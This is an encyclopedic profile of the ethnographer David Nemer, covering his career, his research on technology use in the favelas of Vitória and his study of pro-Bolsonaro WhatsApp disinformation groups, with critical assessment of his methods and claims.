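# David Nemer: career, research and public commentary

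## Who is David Nemer, and how did he move from computer science to media studies?

David Nemer is a Brazilian ethnographer of technology and an Associate Professor of Media Studies at the University of Virginia. As an ethnographer, he spends long periods among people who use computers, phones and messaging apps, observing and interviewing them. He has two main bodies of work. The first, set out in *Technology of the Oppressed* (2022), is about how residents of the favelas of Vitória, a Brazilian state capital, use digital technology and adapt it to their needs. The second is about the WhatsApp groups in which supporters of Jair Bolsonaro campaigned for him in the 2018 presidential election.

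Nemer won his book prizes for his favela work, but reporters tend to interview him about Bolsonaro's movement and the platforms it uses. He is affiliated with the Berkman Klein Center, an internet research centre at Harvard, whose page *David Nemer* lists his press appearances. These include the Financial Times, The New York Times and a January 2023 Mother Jones interview about his prediction of a "January 6-like event" after Brazil's elections.

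He did not start out in any of this. His first degree was in computer science, and so was his master's.

### Vitória

Nemer, born in 1983, grew up in Vitória in a white, upper-class family and went to private schools. He mentions this in his book because it affected what he could see when he later did research in the city.

A favela is a low-income Brazilian urban settlement, often on a hillside, that grew largely without state planning. According to Nemer, the first favelas appeared in Rio de Janeiro in the nineteenth century, when freed and runaway enslaved people settled on the hills because no policy gave them anywhere else to live. The word comes from Favella, the name later given to Providência, a hill where impoverished soldiers settled in the late 1890s after returning from the Canudos war. Newspapers did not begin using it for poor hillside settlements in general until the 1910s.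 Nemer cites the 2010 census, which counted 6,329 favelas with about 12 million residents.

Nemer writes that as a boy, like many outsiders, he blamed the favelas for most of the city's troubles, and that he heard nothing at home, on the news or in soap operas to suggest otherwise. Documentaries about footballers from poor communities gave him a kinder picture, as did playing volleyball for Álvares Cabral, a club that drafted players from all over the state whatever their class or race. Friends he made there showed him around their neighbourhoods, and he began to read about these places and talk with residents. His schoolfriends put his interest down to "forbidden fruit syndrome".

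Nemer earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from FAESA, a private college in Vitória, in 2006, and another in business administration from UFES, the state's federal university, in 2007 (the dates are from his University of Virginia faculty profile, *David Nemer*). While studying computer science, he helped develop two digital inclusion programmes and taught basic computing in them to favela residents. Nemer uses "digital inclusion" to mean that people have physical access to technology and also make it their own to improve their lives. He says he used the classes to learn about his students' lives as well as to teach them.

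Nemer described those classrooms about fifteen years later, after reading a good deal of Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who argued that the oppressed must take part in their own liberation. His description may therefore make him sound more like an ethnographer than he was at the time. He says his wish to tell the favelas' side of the story stayed latent until his doctorate. Before that, he continued in computer science with a master's at Saarland University in Germany, which he finished in 2010.

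### Indiana, and the turn away from computer science

Nemer made the change at Indiana University, where he earned a PhD in Computing, Culture, and Society in 2015. Indiana University's *David Nemer* places the programme within informatics, a field close to computer science. The programme broadly covers computing as a part of social life, and its students use the methods of social science rather than building systems. The interests Indiana lists for him include international development, community informatics, human-computer interaction, and Science and Technology Studies.

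That last field, STS for short, studies how societies shape science and technology and how science and technology shape societies. Nemer takes up a well-known STS argument by Langdon Winner that the artifacts people design carry particular forms of power and authority, which encourage some attitudes and discourage others. This view leads researchers to ask whom a program serves and who decided that, whereas Nemer's earlier training taught him to ask whether it runs correctly.

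Two teachers stand out in Nemer's acknowledgements. He thanks the late David Hakken, an anthropologist of computing, for "tremendous intellectual and personal support" as he left computer science for STS and anthropology. He also thanks his adviser, Eden Medina, a historian of technology, for her patience, teaching and dedication. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, so they are poor evidence of who influenced whom, but there is some support elsewhere. Hakken and Nemer co-wrote a 2015 article on the future of community informatics, and the introduction to Nemer's book names Medina among the scholars he was joining, who trace how people have rallied against structural forces. Nemer says his doctorate gave him the methods and literature to study favelas and help others understand them.

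His other main field is ICT for Development (ICT4D, or ICTD), research on information and communication technology in poorer communities and countries. He joined it as a critic of its early work, which he argues judged technology in the Global South almost entirely by measurable economic benefit, as though poor people used computers only to raise their incomes. He counts himself among the researchers now challenging that approach. In 2020, he and Caroline Stratton published a review of ICTD research in Latin America.

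Nemer's publication record is consistent with a clean break in subject. dblp, the main computer science bibliography, lists nothing from his Saarland years. Its earliest entry for him dates from 2013 and already concerns the "digital artifacts of the marginalized in Brazil". He published his first book, *Favela Digital*, the same year. He gave up computer science as a method but kept a good part of its audience, and much of his most recognized work appeared at computer science conferences, above all CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction.

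### Kentucky, Havana and South Asia

After his doctorate, Nemer taught at the University of Kentucky. He added Eastern Kentucky, in Appalachia, to his field sites, which also include Guadalajara, Mexico. His most decorated papers from these years came from two collaborations further afield, in which others were the lead authors.

The Cuban one was with Michaelanne Dye, Neha Kumar, Amy Bruckman and others. Home internet access was rare in Cuba, and the team interviewed and observed people in Havana to learn how they managed. The first paper, in 2017, was about the city's parks, where the state had set up public Wi-Fi. The next, in 2018, was about El Paquete Semanal, "the weekly package", a large collection of films, series, software and other files that Cubans copy between drives and carry around the country. The researchers treated it as an offline internet and found that it depends on a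 human infrastructure of people who gather, copy and deliver the files and adapt the selection to what customers want. A 2019 paper, *If it Rains, Ask Grandma to Disconnect the Nano*, focused on the upkeep of StreetNet, a network that Havana residents built by linking their homes with cables and antennas. The nano is a small rooftop antenna, and disconnecting it is the sort of household chore that keeps the network running. Nemer was second author on all three papers. He also led a shorter 2018 paper on Airbnb and the emotional labour it requires of Cuban hosts.

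Nemer later reused the phrase "human infrastructure" to describe the people who made and spread false stories for Bolsonaro.

The South Asian studies came out of contacts Nemer made while spending time at Microsoft Research India and Google Research. Nithya Sambasivan, whom he thanks among the colleagues he met through those visits, led both papers, which drew on interviews with women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The first, in 2018, found that women whose relatives expected to borrow and look through their phones kept some privacy by such means as locking particular apps, deleting messages or avoiding certain uses altogether. *"They Don't Leave Us Alone Anywhere We Go"* (2019) found that most of the women interviewed regularly dealt with online abuse, mainly cyberstalking, impersonation and leaks of personal content, which harmed their reputations and sometimes their physical safety.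 They mostly sought help through informal channels such as family and friends, and seldom from the police or through the platforms' own tools. Safety features that assume each phone has one user, or that victims will file reports, would miss much of this. Nemer was one of nine authors on the first paper and one of ten on the second.

Both collaborations won prizes. The list in the University of Virginia's *Prof. David Nemer* gives conferences and years without naming papers, but in most cases only one paper fits:

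| Award | Paper |
|---|---|
| CHI honourable mention, 2017 | The parks of Havana |
| Distinguished paper at SOUPS, a conference on usable privacy and security, 2018 | Women's privacy on mobile phones in South Asia |
| CHI best paper, 2019 | Digital abuse in South Asia |
| Honourable mention at CSCW, a conference on cooperative work and computing, 2019 | Either StreetNet or a study of digital nomads' shared spaces |
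| Runner-up for the SOUPS Impact Award, 2024 | Women's privacy on mobile phones in South Asia |

The El Paquete paper, probably the easiest of them to explain to a stranger, does not appear to have won anything.

### Virginia

Nemer moved to the University of Virginia in about 2019 or 2020. Kentucky's communication and information college gave him a research award for 2018–19, and by 2021 he had earned a master's degree in anthropology at Virginia. He already had a doctorate and did not need another master's, so the degree seems best understood as completing the training in anthropology that Hakken had started. Nemer credits Virginia's anthropologists with "leading me on the journey of becoming an anthropologist". His post is in media studies, with affiliations in anthropology and Latin American studies.

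He arrived as an assistant professor and was probably promoted to associate professor in late 2022 or 2023. DLF Forum's *David Nemer* (2022), a notice for his keynote at a digital libraries conference, still lists him as an assistant professor. By April 2024 the University of Virginia was listing him as an associate professor.

At Virginia he also directs the Technopolitics and Democracy lab. *David Nemer*, from the university's Karsh Institute, which studies democracy, lists him as faculty co-lead of a separate group with a similar name, the Digital Technology for Democracy Lab. He appears to share that role with Lauren Bridges, another media scholar.

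Sources differ on whether Nemer also directs the Latin American Studies programme. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center calls him the programme's director, but a University of Virginia staff listing gives that title to Mahler, an associate professor of Spanish, and lists Nemer only as a member of the media studies faculty. The university is more likely to be right about its own programme, but neither entry is dated, so he may have held the post before or after Mahler.

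### Harvard and Princeton

Nemer is a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a looser affiliation than a professorship, and biographical notes on him nearly always mention Harvard. According to the centre's *Frequently Asked Questions*, senior staff and faculty directors choose associates by invitation, there is no separate application, and each associate's involvement varies. The centre offers no courses or degrees. It takes no institutional position on policy but encourages its members to state theirs, so Nemer speaks for himself when he criticises a technology company.

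The affiliation seems to have begun in 2021 or 2022. The Berkman Klein Center did not include him among the new and returning associates it announced for 2020–21, although it could still add people during that year, and he has the title in the 2022 conference notice. The centre's directory, *People*, still listed him at the start of December 2026.

Nemer's second Harvard connection was a temporary post at the Institute for Rebooting Social Media, a three-year project at Berkman Klein. He was one of its first nine visiting scholars, for 2022–23, and the post included part of the year in residence at Harvard Law School. Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the Institute for Rebooting Social Media's 2022-23 Visiting Scholars* (2022) describes his project as building an infrastructure for monitoring and analysing online disinformation campaigns during Brazil's election year. Nemer uses "disinformation"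 for falsehood meant to mislead, as distinct from misinformation, which may mislead without anyone intending it. The distinction matters here because a campaign implies that somebody is running it, while someone who forwards a false story may well believe it. Some profiles still list the visiting post as current.

*David Nemer*, a profile from CASTAC, a network for anthropologists of science and computing, describes him as an affiliated scholar at Princeton's Brazil Lab. His biographies at Virginia don't mention the affiliation, so it may have lapsed.

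His honours since 2020 have come from outside the computing conferences, except for the 2024 SOUPS runner-up place, which was for a 2018 paper. *Technology of the Oppressed* won the 2022 Marcel Roche Award from the Latin American association for social studies of science and technology and the 2024 Sally Hacker Prize from the Society for the History of Technology. In 2023, the information technology and politics section of the American Political Science Association gave him its award for public-facing scholarship.

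## What did he find in the favelas of Vitória?

Nemer found that favela residents got far more out of shared and worn-out computers than the officials who supplied them had planned. They rewired and repaired equipment, used computer shops as refuges from the drug gangs, and posted photographs when writing was hard for them. He also found that this did little to change how richer people in Vitória treated the residents.

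Most of his evidence comes from two periods of fieldwork, in June and July 2012 and from April to October 2013. He worked in four neighbouring favelas: Bairro da Penha, Gurigica, Itararé and São Benedito. These and five other neighbourhoods form the area that city hall calls Polygonal 1 and residents call the Território do Bem, or Territory of Good. According to Nemer, residents chose their own name partly because they disagreed with the city about the boundaries between neighbourhoods. A man called Gil told him that the sign on his street said he lived in Jaburú, "but I can tell you that I don't!"

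### The setting and the fieldwork

About 31,000 people lived in the Território do Bem at the 2010 census. Over 84 percent of households had less than R$1,245 a month, or roughly US$470 at an exchange rate Nemer uses. Unemployment was 15 percent. Only 17.5 percent of workers had a signed work card, which Brazilian employees need to claim unemployment insurance.

Vitória was one of the best-connected cities in Brazil. Citywide, 68 percent of the population had a home computer with internet access, but that average obscures a sharp divide. Nemer mapped the city's 79 neighbourhoods by income and race and found that one road, Leitão da Silva Avenue, separates the mostly white, richer ones from those where most poorer Black and Brown residents live.

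People without a connection at home went to a telecenter, a publicly funded centre with free computers, or to a LAN house, a private shop that rents them out by the hour. In his dissertation, *Rethinking Digital Inequalities* (2015), Nemer studied people's experiences of using these places to examine whether technology gives people power or takes it away. He observed and interviewed users, transcribed and coded the interviews, and checked them against other sources. He used a separate consent form for children and their parents.

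He met most of his informants in the centres, according to *Digital Favelas*, an article he wrote as a doctoral student for EPIC, a network that promotes ethnography in industry. Community leaders, LAN house owners and telecenter staff helped him find his way around and win people's trust. He needed the help because a drug war was going on, and he was in the middle of three shootings. Recruiting this way favours people who already used computers, and probably those who got on with the owners.

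During the research, Nemer lived at his mother's home in Bairro Vermelho, an upper-class neighbourhood about a mile from the favelas. He calls this a "useful distance" and acknowledges the difference in power between himself, a white upper-class man, and the people he interviewed. Some of his friends thought he was mad to risk his life "to teach poor people how to use computers".

Residents fell silent at the word "research" because, they said, earlier researchers had treated them as "laboratory rats" and then described their lives in ways they did not recognise. Nemer instead treated people as "conversational partners", listened without judging, and tried to amplify their voices rather than speak for them. This was a decent approach, though he still chose whom to quote and which theory to use in interpreting what they said.

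He has since described the book as a ten-year study. That fits how long he has known the place, but he did most of the fieldwork in eight or nine months, when many poor Brazilians still depended on shared computers to get online.

### Mundane Technology

Nemer's theory in *Technology of the Oppressed* starts with Freire, whose *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* (1968) inspired the book's title. Freire described oppression as exploitation, violence and a failure "to recognize others as persons". He called one of its basic elements prescription, meaning that the oppressor dictates how the oppressed should behave and imposes his own way of seeing things on them.

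Nemer extends Freire's idea of the oppressor from people to objects, following the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who argued that artifacts can also dictate what people do. For example, a job site that rejects any application without a postcode shuts out people whose street doesn't have one, even if nobody at the company meant to. Nemer's own main example is Google. He relies on Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, which shows that search results repeat the racist and sexist beliefs of the surrounding society. In his account, favela residents face prescriptions in software as well as in laws and city boundaries, and he even calls oppression an "inevitable outcome" of their digital lives.

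Freire's answer to prescription was *conscientização*, which means learning to see the contradictions in one's society and acting against them. Nemer uses the term Mundane Technology for the way people do this with the technology available to them.

The phrase "mundane technology" predates Nemer. Paul Dourish and colleagues had used it for commonplace things such as texting and email, and the sociologist Mike Michael for technologies "whose novelty has worn off". Other scholars, including Trevor Pinch and David Edgerton, had called for less study of innovation and more of what people use every day. Nemer shares this interest in the ordinary, but he uses Mundane Technology to mean a process in which oppressed people adapt everyday devices, practices and spaces to ease their oppression. For example, somebody might keep a battered keyboard working so that the neighbours can apply for jobs.

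Nemer says he offers a way of understanding oppression, not a set of techniques for ending it. He also says Freire invited this sort of borrowing by asking educators to "re-create and rewrite" his ideas.

### Pedro's morning

Nemer opens the book with Pedro, a 25-year-old Black man who arrives at a LAN house to write a CV and can afford thirty minutes on the computer. He hates technology and hunts for each key as he types in a pirated copy of Word. Pedro has just lost his job at a car wash for being late too often. He explains that a shootout the day before had kept everyone indoors until ten. The previous week, he had gone to try to get a work card, which his employer had not been signing, and had spent hours in a public hospital after hurting his finger while mending his roof.

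When asked about his plans, Pedro says he has none: "Things are just prescribed to me and I can only react to them." His answer is so close to Freire that Nemer hardly needs to add any theory. But Pedro was presumably speaking Portuguese and the English is Nemer's, so some of the resemblance may come from the translation.

Pedro thinks of looking for work at the mall but decides against it, because he expects the rich people there to assume he has come to cause trouble. Nemer takes him to a telecenter down the road, which Pedro had not known about. An hour later Pedro is still there, browsing a job site and talking about uploading his CV. He doubts Google will have anything about the favelas, but he searches for Bairro da Penha and is delighted to find results. He goes quiet when he clicks on the images, which are all about crime, drug traffickers and tragedy. He asks whether Nemer, who knows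 about technology, can fix this. Nemer says he can't. On his way out, Pedro says "Maybe we can" to the staff member who had helped him.

Pedro's story illustrates several parts of the theory. His employer and the mall's customers already limit what he can do before he touches a computer. On the computer, he then finds both a route to a job and a humiliating picture of his home. He ends up more aware of how outsiders see him, which is the first half of *conscientização*. The second half, action, is still only a hope.

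The case is weaker as evidence about algorithms, because Pedro's search doesn't show whether the results came from Google's ranking or from the press coverage available to it. If newspapers mostly photographed Bairro da Penha after shootings, even a neutral search engine would have shown mostly negative pictures, with the same effect on Pedro.

### Repair

Favela residents were used to building what the state had not. The first families took the land in 1954, after the police had driven them off six times, and cut the streets themselves with machetes and hoes. Neighbours still gather to pave a road or put in a sewer, a custom called *mutirão*.

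Nemer found that residents applied the same habit to the internet. Providers claimed there were too few customers on the hill to justify better lines, but a telecenter user called Rafael pointed out that blue cables ran from every light pole to every house. In EPIC, Nemer describes a LAN house owner, Fernando, who learned networking from Google and YouTube and took out a faster connection at his uncle's house, which was in a richer neighbourhood on the border of the favela. Another, Jairo, used 15 routers and 500 metres of cable to connect his shop and the homes around it. A third, Alex, repaired computers that his neighbours had bought in instalments over 48 months and did not know how to look after. He often used recycled circuit boards to keep the price down.

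Brazilians call this sort of improvisation *gambiarra*, and an illegal tap on the electricity supply a *gato* ("cat"). Residents' *gatos* disrupted the power to the LAN houses, so one household's fix could cut off all of a shop's customers.

Heavy use had rubbed the letters off many of the shared keyboards, which made typing even harder for beginners who already found the layout confusing. Maria, who was learning to type, said that when she finally found the right letter, "I don't push it, I punch it!" A survey of internet access would have counted her as connected even though she struggled to type.

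In the same article, Nemer calls the favela "our mundane future" because he thinks most of the world's people will probably live in similar conditions. He suggests that planners of smart cities could learn from its residents' habits of walking and helping each other. This suggestion is a little too cheerful, since many of these habits come from having no alternative. He concedes that nobody expects a few repairmen to fix the larger problems.

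### Telecenters and LAN houses

For years the Brazilian government treated digital exclusion mainly as a shortage of computers. In 2005 it put over US$400 million into programmes and equipment to give poor people access to technology. Nemer follows one scheme, Casa Brasil, which was meant to open 1,000 centres but opened 76. By 2010 only 56 were running. The telecenter he studied in Itararé was a former Casa Brasil unit that had stayed open with money from a later federal programme.

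The first chain of LAN houses opened in São Paulo in 1998, and well-off teenagers went there to play the shooting game Counter-Strike. The state of Rio de Janeiro banned the shops within a kilometre of any school, and until 2010 Brazilian law classed them with gambling houses. As richer families got broadband at home, the shops disappeared from their neighbourhoods and spread in the favelas, where an hour cost between one and two US dollars. By 2009 they accounted for 82 percent of internet access in poor areas, and the government had begun to see them as a means of digital inclusion.

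Nemer found that people used LAN houses and telecenters for much besides computing. Teenagers met their friends and did homework there. Some mothers were glad that LAN houses kept their children away from the drug cartels, and even traffickers respected the telecenters. Residents without a proper address could have their post sent to a LAN house. Telecenter staff ran workshops on CVs and job interviews, which were closer to what the government had intended.

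Officials had hoped the centres would increase employment, but studies of computer courses in telecenters had found that few people got better jobs afterwards. The most visited sites in such centres were social networks, games, sports and entertainment. Nemer argues against dismissing this as wasted time, because safety, friendship and self-respect are benefits too. The observations about safety and post support his argument. It is a risky argument, though, because one could claim intangible benefits for almost any public programme that missed its targets, and Nemer's evidence does not show how large the benefits were here or what else might have provided them.

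### Selfies, women and the mall

Nemer argues that selfies were useful to residents, who posted them to let relatives know they were all right without having to write a caption. Selfies also made it possible for people who struggled with a keyboard to say something in public. Some carried messages about life in the favela that only others who lived there would understand. Nemer connects this with what Freire called the culture of silence, and describes people who post selfies as becoming "voiceful".

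This claim is stronger in some cases than in others. A photograph is plainly useful when a mother can see from it that her son is safe. Reading a selfie as a protest against inequality takes more interpretation, especially if outsiders are not supposed to recognize the protest.

The centres did not serve everyone equally. Nemer titled one part of his dissertation "LAN houses are for boys and Telecenters are for girls". In the book, he describes the centres as places where women faced oppression, and telecenters as safer for them but limited. He writes that some women were preyed on because they were at once poor, female and Black, and that these disadvantages interact rather than simply add up. Digital technology could make women's situation better or worse. The book's chapter on this also discusses feminist criticism of Freire, who tends to depict the oppressed as men.

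The limits are clearest in the chapter on shopping malls. Young people from the favelas used Facebook to organise *rolezinhos*, or "little strolls", in which large groups met at a mall to have fun. The police responded with violence. Nemer calls richer shoppers' reaction the "Orkutization" of malls. Orkut was a Google social network, and better-off Brazilians used "Orkutization" to complain that poor people had joined a website and spoiled it. One young man asked Nemer what the point was of learning to create digital content if "people will still look down on me simply because I'm Black".

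Something similar happened in the mass protests of June 2013, during the second phase of fieldwork. Favela organisers tried to draw attention to their own problems, but members of the upper classes defined the demands that reached the government. Later in the book, Nemer discusses the pro-Bolsonaro WhatsApp groups and more recent events, including the delivery drivers' strikes of July 2020.

### Does the theory explain anything?

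Nemer has published this material in several forms. *Favela Digital* (2013), a book of photographs mostly by local photographers, came out the year he finished the main fieldwork. Editora Milfontes, a publisher in Vitória, released the Portuguese edition of *Technology of the Oppressed* in 2021. The English edition, from MIT Press, followed a year later and is free to read online.

In *Review of David Nemer's Technology of the Oppressed*, the historian Pagliarini (2022) called the book a "rich examination" of how technology has changed social relations among poorer Brazilians. He especially liked how Nemer relates online communities to physical places such as LAN houses and malls. He noted that some would find "oppression" too strong a word for the effects of Facebook or WhatsApp, but did not say that he did. The main lesson he drew from the book is that, without real political reform, the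 people who use digital technology most effectively will probably be those who already have power.

Geographers have also discussed the book. In 2023, *The AAG Review of Books* published an eleven-page discussion between Nemer and five other scholars. The panel was not entirely independent, since Nemer thanks the first scholar listed, Matthew Wilson, in the book for "guidance and unconditional support". Norris (2025) reviewed the book for the *Journal of Latin American Geography* three years after it came out.

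Nemer's dissertation gives some reason to doubt that Mundane Technology adds anything to the stories. It already had chapters on repair, the centres and social media, with sections on selfies and malls, but he organised them around empowerment as the removal of "unfreedom", an idea associated with the economist Amartya Sen. The findings stayed largely the same when he changed theories, which suggests that they don't depend on Mundane Technology.

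The definition is also a problem. If Mundane Technology means adapting technology to ease oppression, then every example of it eases oppression, and a failed attempt would seem not to count. Researchers therefore couldn't use the term to discover that selfies, for example, make no difference. It works better as a reminder to look at such uses of technology, and ICTD researchers who counted only jobs and income needed that reminder.

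Prescription is the more useful idea because it leads a researcher to ask who set the rules of a place or program and whom those rules suit. A LAN house could give a teenage boy a place away from the gangs but discourage his sister from going in. A researcher could record both outcomes with Nemer's older framework, but prescription helps explain why they differ.

Nemer admits that the book's division of people into oppressed and oppressors may set up a "false dichotomy", because nobody is ever fully oppressed. He keeps the terms to draw attention to people's ability to fight back. This answers the charge that his scheme makes the oppressed too passive, but the term "oppressor" is also hard to apply. Traffickers in the Território do Bem terrorised residents but also kept a kind of order that made many of them feel safer. Men mistreated by employers and police could themselves make a LAN house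 unpleasant for women. It is hard to identify any oppressor in Pedro's Google search.

One resident quoted in the book, Neiriele, did not blame white people or the rich neighbourhoods for the state of the city. "Everyone is inserted into this perverse logic," she said, adding that it was fair to no one. The distinction works if it describes a relationship in which the same person can be on different sides at different times, but sorting people into two fixed groups doesn't fit what Nemer found in his own fieldwork.

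### The disinformation booklet

Nemer later returned to the same favelas to study false information. In *New booklet published*, a message to a mailing list of internet researchers, he announced *Technology and Disinformation in the Território do Bem*, a booklet in Portuguese and English from Editora Milfontes. The research had taken over a year. He wrote that the month marked 13 years since he began his relationship with the area, which would date the message to about mid-2025.

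The participatory project is part of a plan to set up a local lab where residents would do their own research. Residents had complained of being treated like laboratory rats, and this plan offers them more than sympathetic listening. Nemer has since studied online betting in the same neighbourhoods and links gambling debts there to violence against women.

According to Nemer, favela residents' engagement with disinformation is "significantly lower than among individuals from higher social classes". This is the booklet's main finding, and it contradicts a stereotype that favelas are hubs of disinformation because their residents lack education. DTD Lab's *Technology & Disinformation*, the project's page at the University of Virginia, repeats this almost word for word. Neither the message nor the page gives a sample size, a method or any percentages.

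The claim is a comparison, so it needs figures for richer Brazilians gathered in the same way as those for the favelas. It also depends on what "engagement" means, since people can see a false story without believing it, or forward it without reading it. People who spend less time online or have less mobile data might share fewer false stories for reasons unrelated to judgement. Bolsonaro's support in 2018 was stronger among richer voters, so a study that mainly counted falsehoods aimed at his supporters would tend to find more engagement among the rich, whatever their schooling.

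## What did he find in pro-Bolsonaro WhatsApp groups?

Nemer's best-known work on false information came before the booklet and concerns Brazil's 2018 presidential election. In WhatsApp groups that backed Jair Bolsonaro, the far-right candidate, he found that a few people supplied false stories, loyalists promoted them and expelled doubters, and ordinary members passed them on to family and friends. His evidence for how the groups worked is fairly good. He also concluded that they helped Bolsonaro win, which is much harder to show.

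### How the study began

In December 2017, while Nemer was doing fieldwork in Vitória, Neuza, a 27-year-old woman, showed him a video from a WhatsApp group named "Bolsonaro our president". In it, Bolsonaro told a congresswoman from the left-wing Workers' Party that he would not rape her because she did not deserve it. The caption read "This is how we treat communists". Neuza condemned the video. Somebody had added her to the group, and she had stayed because she knew three of the members and thought it was a chat among friends. By the time she spoke to Nemer, she found the group annoying and did not know how to leave.

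Strangers had instead joined groups that two other women, Fátima and Regina, already belonged to. Two men Fátima didn't know had entered her church's group and kept talking about the evils of socialism. "But wasn't Jesus Christ a socialist?" she asked.

Three of Nemer's cousins were posting pro-Bolsonaro memes and homemade falsehoods in the family chat, and most of it matched what Neuza and Regina were receiving. When he asked who had made it, his cousins always said they didn't know and had got it from another group. Reid (2019) reports in *Q&A*, an interview for the University of Virginia's news site, that Nemer was perplexed to see well-educated friends and relatives believe such stories. He decided to find out where the stories came from.

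### Why WhatsApp?

About 120 million of Brazil's 210 million people used WhatsApp in 2018. In *The Human Infrastructure of Fake News in Brazil*, Nemer (2021) attributes its popularity largely to price. An ordinary text message could cost around 55 times as much as in North America. WhatsApp was practically free because mobile operators didn't count its traffic against customers' data allowances, a practice called zero-rating. Facebook had arranged this with Brazilian operators after buying WhatsApp.

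Other internet access was expensive. According to The Conversation's *WhatsApp skewed Brazilian election, proving social media's danger to democracy*, a broadband connection could cost up to 15 percent of a household's income. Because of zero-rating, a customer who had run out of credit could still receive a false story on WhatsApp but could not open a newspaper's website to check it.

WhatsApp also encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. Facebook found and removed a network of 196 pages and 87 accounts in Brazil that year, but WhatsApp's staff could not inspect messages in the same way.

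The WhatsApp feature that most interested Nemer was its lack of a ranked feed. Facebook uses an algorithm to choose which posts each user sees, but no algorithm selected messages for Fátima's church group, so a false story appeared there only if someone posted it. Nemer describes WhatsApp as "peer-to-peer", which is not quite right, since messages pass through the company's servers.

### Four groups

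*A infraestrutura humana da desinformação* (Nemer and Marks, 2025) describes how Nemer searched YouTube for "Bolsonaro WhatsApp grupo", looked for videos with public invitations in their descriptions, and joined the first four groups whose links worked. He began monitoring the groups in March 2018, when they had 160 members on average, and visited them every day for one to two hours. At the height of the campaign, each group received about 1,000 messages a day. In August, he did a first thematic analysis, identifying and grouping recurring patterns in the material. He sorted the members into three types.

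At 1,000 messages each, four groups would produce 4,000 a day. Nemer would have had to read more than 30 a minute to get through them in a two-hour visit, so he must have skimmed or read selectively at the peak, unless he went back to the messages later. Reading this way is normal in ethnography, but it means his account is based on what caught his attention rather than on a count.

He has described the study in different ways. Nieman Lab's *What to know about WhatsApp in Brazil ahead of Sunday’s election* (2018), which quotes an article he wrote for The Guardian, gives 1,000 messages as the average over four months, not the peak. In the Guardian article, he called the loyalists "Bolsominions", a mocking name that he later replaced with "Bolso-army". In his interview with Reid, he said the people who created the stories had their own small groups and passed the stories to larger groups of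 loyalists, and then to still larger groups of ordinary voters. In later accounts, all three types of people are in every group. The later accounts fit his evidence better, because he had joined four public groups but no private groups where the creators might have met.

Anyone with the link could join the groups, as Nemer did, so members had little reason to expect privacy, but joining a public group is different from agreeing to take part in research. Nemer and Marks do not discuss consent or say whether members knew that a researcher was reading their messages. They refer readers to an appendix in Nemer's book for more on the method. Announcing himself would probably have ended the study, since the groups' administrators removed anyone they took for an infiltrator. He identifies the one member he quotes, Carlos, only by first name.

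Nemer and Marks do discuss whether it is ethical to tell the stories of people who cause harm. They argue that understanding what draws people into this work may help prevent it. In his favela research, by contrast, Nemer wanted to amplify the voices of the people he studied.

The work could also be dangerous. Patrícia Campos Mello, a Folha de S.Paulo reporter who had investigated pro-Bolsonaro messaging, received threats and had her WhatsApp account hacked. One of the newspaper's WhatsApp numbers received 220,000 messages in four days, according to Nieman Lab. By 2021, Nemer was using a separate phone for the groups.

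### Influencers, the Bolso-army and average Brazilians

Nemer describes the groups as a pyramid. The Influencers, only four or five in each group, were at the top. They posted once or twice a day and, unlike influencers on Instagram, did not want to be noticed. They made or brought in new material, posted the same items in several groups at once, and sent members to attack YouTube and Facebook videos critical of Bolsonaro in the comments.

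The Bolso-army ranked below the Influencers and consisted of loyal supporters who helped run the groups. They endorsed what the Influencers posted and spread it to other groups, Twitter and Facebook. Nemer saw people removed from the groups for asking why Bolsonaro refused to take part in television debates, how his family had acquired its assets, or what he had done in Congress. People who expressed milder doubts received many passionate messages.

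The vast majority of members were average Brazilians, men and women of different social classes. Many said they had no strong opinion of Bolsonaro before joining. They used the groups to learn about him, check rumours and collect material to share elsewhere. When somebody posted good news about him, they cheered with Brazilian flags or a pointing-finger emoji that stood for a gun, a reference to his promise to relax gun controls.

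Nemer's best example of the Influencers' speed is their response to Marine Le Pen, the French far-right leader. A popular Brazilian publication reported that she had criticised Bolsonaro for saying extreme things that would be unacceptable in France. Within 30 minutes, Influencers had posted a meme calling her a communist. In the usual pattern, the Bolso-army would then have praised the meme and copied it to other groups, and average members would have shared it with their families. Someone who saw the news story later would already have had a reason to dismiss it. However, Nemer gives the timing only for the Influencers' post and does not trace how the meme spread afterwards.

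When David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, spoke well of Bolsonaro, the Influencers similarly produced material presenting the Klan as a creation of the left. They also circulated fake videos of faulty voting machines and a flyer claiming that Fernando Haddad, the Workers' Party candidate, would let men have sex with 12-year-olds. Members even called Veja, a right-leaning magazine, socialist.

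The role of creator is the hardest to establish, because Nemer could see who first posted a picture in a WhatsApp group but not who had made it. An Influencer might have copied it from another group, as his cousins did. Nemer allows for this when he says that Influencers created material "or" brought it in, but elsewhere he says they made it themselves with editing software. This matters because, if most Influencers were copying, he never observed the real top of the pyramid.

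### Did other researchers see the same thing?

Evangelista and Bruno (2019), in *WhatsApp and political instability in Brazil*, followed at least three WhatsApp groups and two on Telegram. They too found little discussion, a few members posting almost everything, and moderators who expelled critics, calling them Workers' Party infiltrators. The moderators also circulated the phone numbers of suspected infiltrators so that other groups could keep them out. One Telegram group became a sales channel for pirated television as soon as the election ended.

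They also drew on a much larger sample of messages, which computer scientists led by Gustavo Resende had collected from 364 public political groups in the month before the first round. Resende's team identified 85 images containing misinformation among tens of thousands. These made up about 1 percent of the images shared but appeared in 44 percent of the groups, and a small number of groups accounted for much of their spread. Of these images, 35 percent appeared on WhatsApp before the web, compared with 3 percent of images that fact-checkers had not reviewed. These findings support Nemer's view that a few people were supplying many groups.

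The 1 percent figure is hard to reconcile with one that Nemer repeats, that more than half of 100,000 widely shared WhatsApp images were misleading or false. The 1 percent is a minimum because fact-checkers review only a few images, but the gap is large enough that neither number should be generalized to WhatsApp as a whole.

Nemer joined only pro-Bolsonaro groups, so he could not say whether the other side behaved differently. Northwestern University's *Right-wing WhatsApp Users in Brazil are Louder, More Active, More Effective* (2019) reports a large-scale analysis of partisan groups, in which right-wing users were better at spreading news, opinions and disinformation. Evangelista and Bruno note that Haddad's campaign reportedly used WhatsApp too, but they found no evidence that the left secretly managed many groups at once.

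### People instead of algorithms

Nemer calls this organisation a human infrastructure. The anthropologist Brian Larkin defines infrastructures as built networks that let goods, people or ideas flow across space, and Nemer argues that people can be the main part of such a network. El Paquete, the Cuban system of copied hard drives, worked this way. In Brazil, influencers, loyalists and ordinary members did the job that cables and software do elsewhere.

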